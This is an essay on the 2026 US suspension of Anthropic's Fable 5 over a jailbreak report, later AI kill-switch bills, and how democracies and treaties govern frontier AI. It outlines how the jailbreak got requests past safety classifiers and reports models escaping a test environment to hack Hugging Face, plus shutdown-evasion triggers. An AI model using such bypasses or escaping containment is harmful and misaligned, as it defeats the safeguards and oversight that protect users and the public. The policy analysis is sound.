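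On June 11 Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called senior officials about a report in which its researchers described getting around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to the Anthropic source, they called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

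At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

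On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

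### How dangerous the jailbreak was

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets around its safeguards. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the jailbreak in Amazon's report made Fable usable as a cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when Amodei refused. In his letter, Lutnick gave a different reason, the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) adds that officials reportedly suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned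 this suspicion to the company.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including a much smaller one. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked what any defender would ask.

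Anthropic also explained why its safeguards had blocked such ordinary work. Fable relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that stop dangerous requests. As a safety margin, Anthropic had set them to stop many requests that were probably harmless too. In its view, Amazon's technique had only got requests within this margin past the classifiers. A worse jailbreak would unlock a particular harmful ability, and a "universal" one would unlock a whole class of them. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable.

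These comparisons make it unlikely that the flaws Amazon reported put anyone in much danger. Similar methods might still have extracted something worse, and the model behind Fable's filters was, by Anthropic's own account, better at hacking than any other. Officials who feared this had some reason to suspend access first and investigate afterwards. As an invented example, suppose the suspension cost users $1 billion and a serious attack would have cost $100 billion. The suspension was then worthwhile if it had more than a 1% chance of preventing the attack. Anthropic's tests are directly relevant to that chance, because withdrawing Fable achieves nothing if an attacker can do the same with a model that is still on sale.

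Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, as S&P Global (2026) reports. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts rated Fable's safeguards more highly than the letter implied.

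Anthropic fixed the problem in under three weeks. Its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. The quick fix gives some support to the official view that Anthropic could have avoided the episode by taking the report more seriously at the start. But the company had only hours to respond before the letter arrived.

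### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. Under the department's regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for specified exports. Officials have often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented.

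Whether the law allowed it depends partly on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possibilities: the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest to treat as technology, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But they stay on the servers when a customer uses Fable, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees who work with the weights directly. Some of those employees might be able to fix the jailbreak.

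The models' answers are a harder case. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and instructions for building certain hacking tools might qualify. Anthropic also clearly releases each answer, since a user receives it. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop.

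That leaves access, which is what the ban stopped. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user types a prompt and gets a reply without ever seeing the weights, the design or the source code. In a 2016 rule, the department explained that potential access alone does not release technology. It had also issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. These opinions were still on the department's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

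The government's best reply is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. If enough access lets someone copy much of what a model can do, access may amount to a slow release of the technology. But ordinary software raises a similar problem, because engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the regulations still don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

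In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control foreigners' remote access to restricted technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress thinks the department lacks this power. The bill is fairly weak evidence, because one chamber's view in 2026 tells us little about what Congress meant in 2018, and the department's own earlier opinions are stronger evidence.

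Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, covers exports that might be diverted to military intelligence in listed countries, including China and Russia. It fits a powerful hacking model well but does not obviously justify cutting off every foreigner. Anthropic already blocked users in China, but the government could argue that a ban limited to China would be easy to evade because a Chinese agent can open an account from Canada.

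The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the United States Code, allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits the subject better, but the department had apparently never used it, and the same section requires consultation within the government and public notice. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two House members from each party asked whether Lutnick had followed that process. Kessler later testified that "is informed" letters do not need the review by other departments that licences receive. That may be true of the first provision, but it does not settle whether the department followed the process required by the second.

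Even if a court had treated access as a release, Anthropic could have argued that Fable fell under the rules' exemption for software that is already widely disseminated, because it had made Fable available to hundreds of millions of people.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the government had this authority. Rozenshtein found it plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review called it a "considerable stretch" to treat an exchange with a chatbot as a release of its technology. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer at Centre Law Group found the government's case persuasive, because a cautious official would stop a possible export first and settle the technical argument later. That is a good reason to want such a power, but it does not show that Congress granted it. The text and the department's past practice gave the government a sound case for controlling the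 weights but a weak one for cutting off ordinary users.

### The letter under *Youngstown*

If the 2018 Act covers access to a model, the letter falls into the first of Justice Jackson's three categories, where the president acts with the authority of Congress and his power is greatest. Jackson also accepted, as Lawfare notes, that Congress may delegate power in broad terms when foreign affairs are at stake, so vague wording in the Act would not by itself defeat the government's case.

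If the Act does not cover access, it matters whether Congress was silent or had decided against such a power. The history favors the president more than it did in the steel seizure case, because the House had just voted to extend export controls to remote access. That suggests the middle category. But if Congress required consultation and public notice before such a control and Lutnick skipped them, the case looks more like the steel seizure, and the president would have to rely on his own power over national security. That power was not enough for Truman, even in wartime.

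The answer therefore depends mainly on whether sending users a model's replies counts as exporting or releasing the model. A judge who thought the question important enough might also require clearer statutory language from Congress under the major questions doctrine.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable and had employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23. It said the directive had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and that the models were "informational materials", which emergency sanctions law exempts. No judge had to rule on these arguments because Legion dropped the suit after the government restored access, according to *Diana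 Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane.

The controls had lasted 18 days, about a third of the time the steel companies needed to get a final ruling. A government that quickly imposes and lifts a control may never have to defend it in court. It can then threaten to do so again, and the next company has to guess whether the threat is lawful.

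### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to restrict its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners before releasing it more widely, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to hold back a model before its launch. On June 26 OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* states that it did so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the process was not "optimal". The administration approved a broad launch in early July.

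The government's request to OpenAI counts against the suspicion that officials had acted against Anthropic purely out of spite over the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth had encouraged that suspicion by citing the June letter as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. Within two weeks, the government wanted something similar from Anthropic's main rival, as an official had said it would for any model at the level of Mythos. Both companies first received an informal request. OpenAI agreed, having just seen what happened when Anthropic did not, so the government didn't need a letter or a legal theory.

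The voluntary framework was ready by its deadline in early August. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration then decided not to publish the framework. The Next Web reports that the framework itself is not classified, but the tests of hacking ability and the threshold for coverage are. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

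People who attended the briefings disclosed some details of the framework. It applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a large gap, because a government can make a company switch off a model on the company's servers but cannot recall copies people have downloaded.

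Keeping the tests secret has a reasonable purpose, since a published list of dangerous hacking tasks could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies that had not attended a briefing might not take part because they knew too little about the procedure. In September, Axios found that people in the industry still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

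On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" here means all AI, not only systems far beyond human ability. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the term but did not change the legal definition of AI (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). On December 3, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

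The companies will therefore be hiring auditors before those standards are due. If they choose and pay the auditors themselves, they will repeat the arrangement that led to false pollution reports in Gujarat. Outside auditors would still improve on the August framework, which deals with the weeks around a model's release and does little about how a company manages risks the rest of the time.

### Licensing without a statute

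The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing, although no law provides for it. The administration decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may use them. The think tank worries that a president could secretly give one party's campaign early access before an election and deny it to the other, or delay one company's model while approving that of a competitor his family had invested in. It does not claim that either has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same.

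The administration answers that the framework is voluntary and that the June order expressly rules out licensing. Kessler's testimony weakens that answer. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies had learned what could happen if they ignored the order's pathway, because his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. A person familiar with the June events had made a similar point to Axios, saying that "Companies will not screw with the White House."

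A company that releases a powerful model without asking breaks no law unless the Commerce Department has already sent it a letter, so the system is not strictly licensing. Developers of open or weaker models are outside it. Some cooperation is also genuine, as Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. But for the few companies with the most capable closed models, the practical effect is close to that of a licence, and in some ways they are worse off than licence applicants. Someone who applies to sell a drug can read the rules, expects a decision with reasons and can challenge a refusal in court.

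Kessler's other defence was that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security. He has a point about speed, since the department acted within about a day of Amazon's call and a new regulation would have taken months. But a statute can also let officials act at once in an emergency and justify themselves shortly afterwards. Biden's order, which Trump cancelled as too burdensome, had only required reports.

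### Proposals to put the power into law

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the June letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, presented the AI Kill Switch Act.

The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow down or shut off a model, after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists some possible triggers: a model hides its abilities, evades a shutdown, escapes human control, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally models that took at least $100 million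 of computing power to develop. The companies would have to report incidents and build the means to shut their systems down, or risk fines of up to $20 million a day.

These triggers are much more specific than "national security", and most concern what a model has already done. A narrow jailbreak like Amazon's might not qualify. But the triggers might also force officials to wait for serious harm before acting. The bill also leaves the decision to one official, who must consult two others, and the president can dismiss all three. In practice a president could probably use the power, or prevent its use, without anyone else's agreement.

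The Center for American Progress describes this bill and another, the Frontier Act, as early attempts to address the problem. It proposes giving the executive a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a vote of Congress to override the restriction. Under *Chadha*, the president could veto such a vote. Congress would keep more control if each restriction lapsed after a few weeks unless Congress or a court extended it.

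Amodei had published his own plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, shortly before Lutnick's letter arrived. It compares advanced models to aircraft, which regulators can ground until they are safe. Models above a certain amount of computing power would need independent tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests pointed to unacceptable risks. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei also asks for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but does not specify what it should be.

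| Power to restrict a model | Who decides | On what grounds | For how long | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's letter | Commerce secretary | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Until further notice | A lawsuit afterwards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | Evading control, deaths or major damage | No limit reported | Consultation with two officials |
| Center for American Progress | The executive | For Congress to define | Temporarily | Disclosure, courts, perhaps an override |
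| Amodei, June | The government | Unacceptable risk in four areas | No fixed limit | Independent tests, guards against favouritism |

Of these, Amodei's June plan does most to separate the person who judges the danger from the person who gives the order. A president who wanted to punish a company would first need outside testers to find something wrong with its model. But he could still ignore a bad result from a company he liked.

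In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei went further. He now wanted government evaluators or other outsiders to work inside the leading companies, and he wanted risk assessments and outside tests to be compulsory for those companies. He also wanted the government to be able to block risky training as well as risky releases. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. Amodei still opposed a general pause. Congress would have to create the power to do all this, since export law would be of little use against a company that trains a model at home and uses it only in its own research, and so exports nothing.

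Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, usually by burdening their smaller competitors. He had previously accused Anthropic of the same thing, saying it spread fear about AI for commercial advantage.

The charge has some merit. Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and large companies can afford tests and auditors more easily than small ones. But a high computing-power threshold would exempt most small developers. The waiting period would hurt the leading company most, because only a company with a much stronger model would have to wait, and its rivals could use the time to catch up. The administration's own framework is at least as open to the charge, since the three leading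 companies commented on the draft and many of their smaller competitors have never been allowed to read the final version.

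## Parliaments, treaties and people without a vote, 2017 to 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5. People in London and Berlin lost access because of a decision by a minister they had no part in choosing. Their own governments would have had to follow quite different rules to make such a decision.

### British ministers and the royal prerogative

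British ministers hold some powers that Parliament never gave them. These powers, called the royal prerogative, once belonged to the monarch personally. They include making treaties, conducting foreign affairs and going to war, and ministers need no parliamentary authority to use them (Torrance, 2023, *The royal prerogative and ministerial advice*).

By convention, the House of Commons now votes before ministers send forces abroad, according to an Oxford University Press study guide. But courts do not enforce conventions. In 2013 MPs rejected air strikes on Syria by 285 to 272, and Prime Minister David Cameron accepted the result. In 2018 Theresa May joined strikes on Syria without asking MPs first.

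The prerogative is much weaker at home. In 1610 the judge Edward Coke held that the king could not change the law by proclamation, and the UK Supreme Court treats this as long settled. A prime minister who wanted to shut down an AI model in a London data centre would therefore need a statute, much as Truman needed one to take over the steel mills.

Britain had its own version of the steel case in 1920. During the First World War the army took over a London hotel, and the government claimed that the prerogative let it do so without owing compensation. The judges held that Parliament had already passed a law on wartime seizures, so ministers had to follow it and pay. A British minister cannot argue, as an American president sometimes can, that the constitution puts a power beyond the legislature's reach. A bare majority in Parliament can take away any prerogative power without facing a prime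 minister's veto, although the prime minister usually leads that majority.

### The *Miller* case

Ministers can make and leave treaties, but they cannot change the law at home. These two rules came into conflict after Britain voted in 2016 to leave the European Union. May's government planned to give formal notice of withdrawal under the prerogative, and Gina Miller, an investment manager, sued. Kluwer Copyright Blog (2017) quotes a judge's remark that the two rules "apparently point in opposite directions".

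On January 24, 2017 the Supreme Court ruled by 8 to 3 that ministers needed an Act of Parliament before they could give notice that Britain was leaving the EU. *New Judgment* (Fairclough, 2017) summarises the Court's reasoning that a 1972 statute had made EU law a source of British law, so leaving the treaties would remove law that Parliament had put in place. Miller's lawyer compared giving notice to pulling a trigger, after which the bullet would hit its target whatever Parliament did. Both sides accepted that Britain could not withdraw the notice, and the Court proceeded on that basis. In 2018 the EU's court decided that Britain could withdraw it.

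Parliament passed the necessary Act within two months, by 494 to 122 in the final Commons vote, so the case changed who made the decision without changing the outcome.

According to 36 Group (2023), a set of barristers' chambers, ministers may still make or leave a treaty if this does not alter domestic law. Suppose Britain joined a treaty limiting AI training, and Parliament gave citizens the right to sue companies that broke the limit. If leaving the treaty would end that right, *Miller* suggests ministers would need Parliament's permission. But Oxford University Press' *The Crown, royal prerogative, and constitutional conventions* doubts that courts will extend the ruling to other treaties, because the EU treaties were unique. Parliament could remove the doubt by requiring its permission in the Act that creates the right to sue.

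### What Burnham proposed

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. He read from a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, gives a transcript. Burnham offered four principles:

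- people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong, and intervene;
- developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies;
- AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

He hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. In the Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

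His own government has little legal power to shape it. Twelve days earlier, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had found that Britain had no legislation for frontier AI. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, and no minister can compel them to provide a model for testing or stop them from releasing it. The committee thought that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable. When Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, asked Burnham whether the companies would go along with his principles, Burnham could only describe his conversations with them.

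Parliament was considering new powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that in August ministers asked for the power to make companies in critical sectors stop using a supplier, possibly without naming it publicly. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). In October the government added a clause on AI. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says it would let ministers inspect AI developers anywhere in the world, require tests and punish developers that refused.

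Smith complains that the clause arrived so late that Parliament had perhaps one day to examine it. The government left the details to later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Parliament can normally accept or reject regulations but not amend them, and the Commons has not rejected any for more than four decades. So although Parliament could control these powers more easily than Congress controls a president's, it may grant them with little debate.

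The other difficulty is that most leading developers are American or Chinese. Britain can threaten to keep them out of its market, but it depends on their models for tasks such as finding flaws in its own software. A British order to switch off an American model would mainly affect British users.

### The European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can require a developer to withdraw an AI model. No American official clearly has a comparable power. Voters do not elect the Commission's 27 members. The AI Act of 2024 puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Only the Commission enforces those duties. Since August 2, 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to restrict,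 withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Elected politicians wrote these rules. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, approved the Act by 523 to 46, and ministers from the national governments approved it in the Council. National leaders nominate the Commission's president, and Parliament votes on the nominee and then on the whole Commission, which it can dismiss by a two-thirds vote. In 1999 a Commission resigned when it expected to lose such a vote.

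The Act also contains something close to the legislative veto that American courts struck down in *Chadha*. The Commission may change the threshold for systemic risk, but the change takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes.

These checks apply to the rules and to the Commission as a whole. If the Commission withdrew one model, Parliament could not reverse the decision even if most members disagreed, though the developer could challenge it in the EU's courts. A Portuguese voter who disliked the decision would struggle to vote out anyone responsible for it. But commissioners from 27 countries and several parties decide together, so one angry politician would find it harder to punish a company than in Washington.

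The Act does not cover military or national security uses of AI, which remain with national leaders. It also applies mainly to models that developers offer in Europe, so it would do little to stop an American company from building superintelligence for its own use.

### Who can join a treaty and who can leave

Suppose the United States, China and other countries wanted a treaty banning the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all mental work) until the countries had agreed that people could control it. An American president could sign it, but 34 senators could be enough to block it. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, with 48 votes for and 51 against. The treaty needed 67 votes to pass.

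The Senate's consent might not be enough to give a treaty full effect. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties bind the United States internationally but do not become domestic law until Congress passes a statute, and that the president cannot make them domestic law alone. A treaty on superintelligence would almost certainly need such a statute to create inspections and penalties for companies, so the House of Representatives would have a say too.

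American presidents often avoid the Senate by making international agreements on their own authority. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement that way in 2016. Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again. A president acting alone could promise to keep government laboratories and the armed forces within a limit on AI, and could use export law to restrict chips. But no existing statute clearly lets him stop an American company from training a model at home, so he might not be able to keep a promise that private companies would also stay within the limit.

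The Constitution does not specify who may withdraw from a treaty. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding the question. Later presidents left two major arms control treaties with Russia on their own authority. A president may therefore need the votes of 67 senators to join a treaty but none to leave it. In 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids a president to withdraw from NATO without an Act of Congress or the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Nobody has tested that law in court. A similar law would matter more for a treaty on superintelligence, because a country that had stopped work could fall badly behind before it noticed that another had resumed.

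| | Who can commit the country | Who must act before it binds companies | Who can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, by treaty | President and two thirds of the Senate | Usually Congress | In practice, the president |
| United States, by the president's agreement | President | Congress, unless a law already gives the power | President |
| United Kingdom | Ministers, though the Commons can delay them repeatedly | Parliament | Ministers, within the limit set by *Miller* |
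| European Union | Council, usually with Parliament's consent | Council and Parliament | Council, usually with Parliament's consent |
| China | Standing committee of the national legislature, for important treaties | Legislature or government | The same standing committee |

### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

No government had proposed such a treaty in detail by early December 2026, but two initiatives in November dealt with part of the problem. On November 9 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call is a political declaration, so nobody can sue a signatory for ignoring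 it. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and each signatory can decide for itself when testing is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

On November 23 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The appeal is not binding, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The UN Security Council can impose duties on every country, and in 2004 it ordered them all to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions, so the Council could not limit American or Chinese AI unless those governments agreed.

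### People who are affected but cannot vote

Even an American president who followed every constitutional rule would be deciding for billions of foreigners. Trump won the 2024 election with about 77 million votes, from fewer than 1% of the world's people. If equal votes give a government its right to rule, as Thomas Christiano argued, it is hard to see what right an American president has to decide the future of Kenyans, who have no vote in American elections.

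The political philosopher Robert Goodin developed this objection in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A democracy cannot settle by vote who should belong to it, because it would first need to know who may vote on that question. Countries usually define membership by territory or nationality. Goodin thought these were rough substitutes for the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

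The June export controls show how hard it is to give a vote only to the people a decision actually affects, because nobody can list those people until the decision is made. If American officials had left Fable alone, its foreign users would have lost nothing and had no claim to a vote. They gain a claim only if the decision goes against them, and by then it is too late to vote on it.

Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. This would give a say to foreigners who used Fable and to those who feared that hackers would use it against them. The second group might have supported the controls. Since almost any decision could affect almost anyone, Goodin accepted that his principle pointed towards giving everyone a vote on everything. Where that was impossible, he suggested limiting what a country may do to outsiders, or making it compensate them.

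Other philosophers deny that being affected by a decision is enough to give someone a say in it. Robert Nozick gave the example of a woman choosing among four suitors. Her choice will deeply affect their lives, but they have no right to vote on it. Similarly, Anthropic's competitors gained customers from the June controls, and hardly anyone would give them a vote for that reason. A narrower principle gives a say only to people whom a government subjects to its laws. This seems too narrow, because the government's June letter was an order to Anthropic, not to its users abroad, so on a strict reading those users had no claim even though the controls were aimed at them. The better objection to the controls is that the government took away, on the basis of nationality, something people relied on and gave them no way to respond.

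### People who are not yet born

Future generations have even less protection than foreigners, who can at least protest. If about 130 million babies are born every year for the next thousand years, they will outnumber everyone alive today by roughly 16 to 1. If each of them had a vote, whoever claimed to speak for them would always outvote the living. Those representatives would be guardians in Robert Dahl's sense, and the people they represented could never dismiss them.

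It is also unclear what it means to affect someone who does not exist yet. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies change who meets whom, and so which children are born. A person born after a government paused AI might never have existed without the pause. If her life was worth living, she could hardly complain that the pause made her worse off. Many philosophers conclude that a choice can be wrong even if it makes no particular person worse off, which weakens the case for thinking of future people as missing voters.

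Governments have tried more modest remedies. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but cannot overrule them. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court struck down part of a climate law because it left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030, when it would severely restrict people's freedom. That ruling protected young people already alive. Either institution could slow a government that was about to do something permanent, but neither could govern in its place.

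### Whether only states can be held to account

Defenders of national leaders reply that nobody else is better placed to decide. The world has no common electorate that could remove a global regulator. States have courts, elections and police, and treaties work because a state can make its own companies comply. If national leaders gave up their authority over AI, it would probably pass to companies or international agencies that answer to even fewer people.

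This reply shows that states are useful, but not that they answer to the right people. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane distinguished a leader's accountability to the people who gave the leader power from accountability to the people the leader affects. An American president can be very accountable to the first group and barely accountable to the second. Elections may even make things worse for foreigners, since a president can gain votes by moving costs or dangers abroad.

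States have still sometimes had to listen to outsiders. In 1998 India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand successfully challenged an American ban on shrimp caught in ways that killed sea turtles. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted the aim of the ban but objected that the United States had negotiated seriously with only some countries and had given exporters no formal chance to be heard. A similar rule for AI could have entitled Fable's foreign users to notice, reasons and an appeal, though not a vote. It would also depend on American consent. The WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because Washington blocked the appointment of its judges.

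### Where the leader is not elected

Accountability to voters is a much weaker defence of leaders' authority in China, where voters do not choose the national leader. Xi Jinping has led the Communist Party since 2012, and in 2018 the national legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the presidency's two-term limit. Under rules from 2023, companies must pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The government therefore already has the power over releases that American officials were improvising in June.

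Xi could probably commit China to a limit on superintelligence faster than any president could commit the United States, since no 34 legislators would dare to refuse. But he could abandon it just as easily, and Chinese courts and newspapers could not expose him if he cheated. Other countries would therefore need to rely more on inspections and less on his word. They would also need some of that protection against an American president, who can withdraw from a treaty unilaterally.

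It is hard to know how many Chinese people accept Xi's right to decide. In a 2024 study in *The China Quarterly*, Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues found that support for the Communist Party approached 90% when they asked directly, but was between 50% and 70% when they used a method that hid each person's answer. Even sincere support alone would give the party legitimacy only in Weber's descriptive sense. The party would still lack the right to rule on Christiano's or Estlund's account, though it might pass Raz's test.

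Under international law, a leader's authority to sign treaties does not depend on how they came to power, so Xi can sign for China on the same terms as an elected president can sign for the United States. Refusing to deal with him would leave everyone, including Chinese citizens, without a limit on one of the two countries most likely to build the technology, and Chinese citizens would still have no vote.
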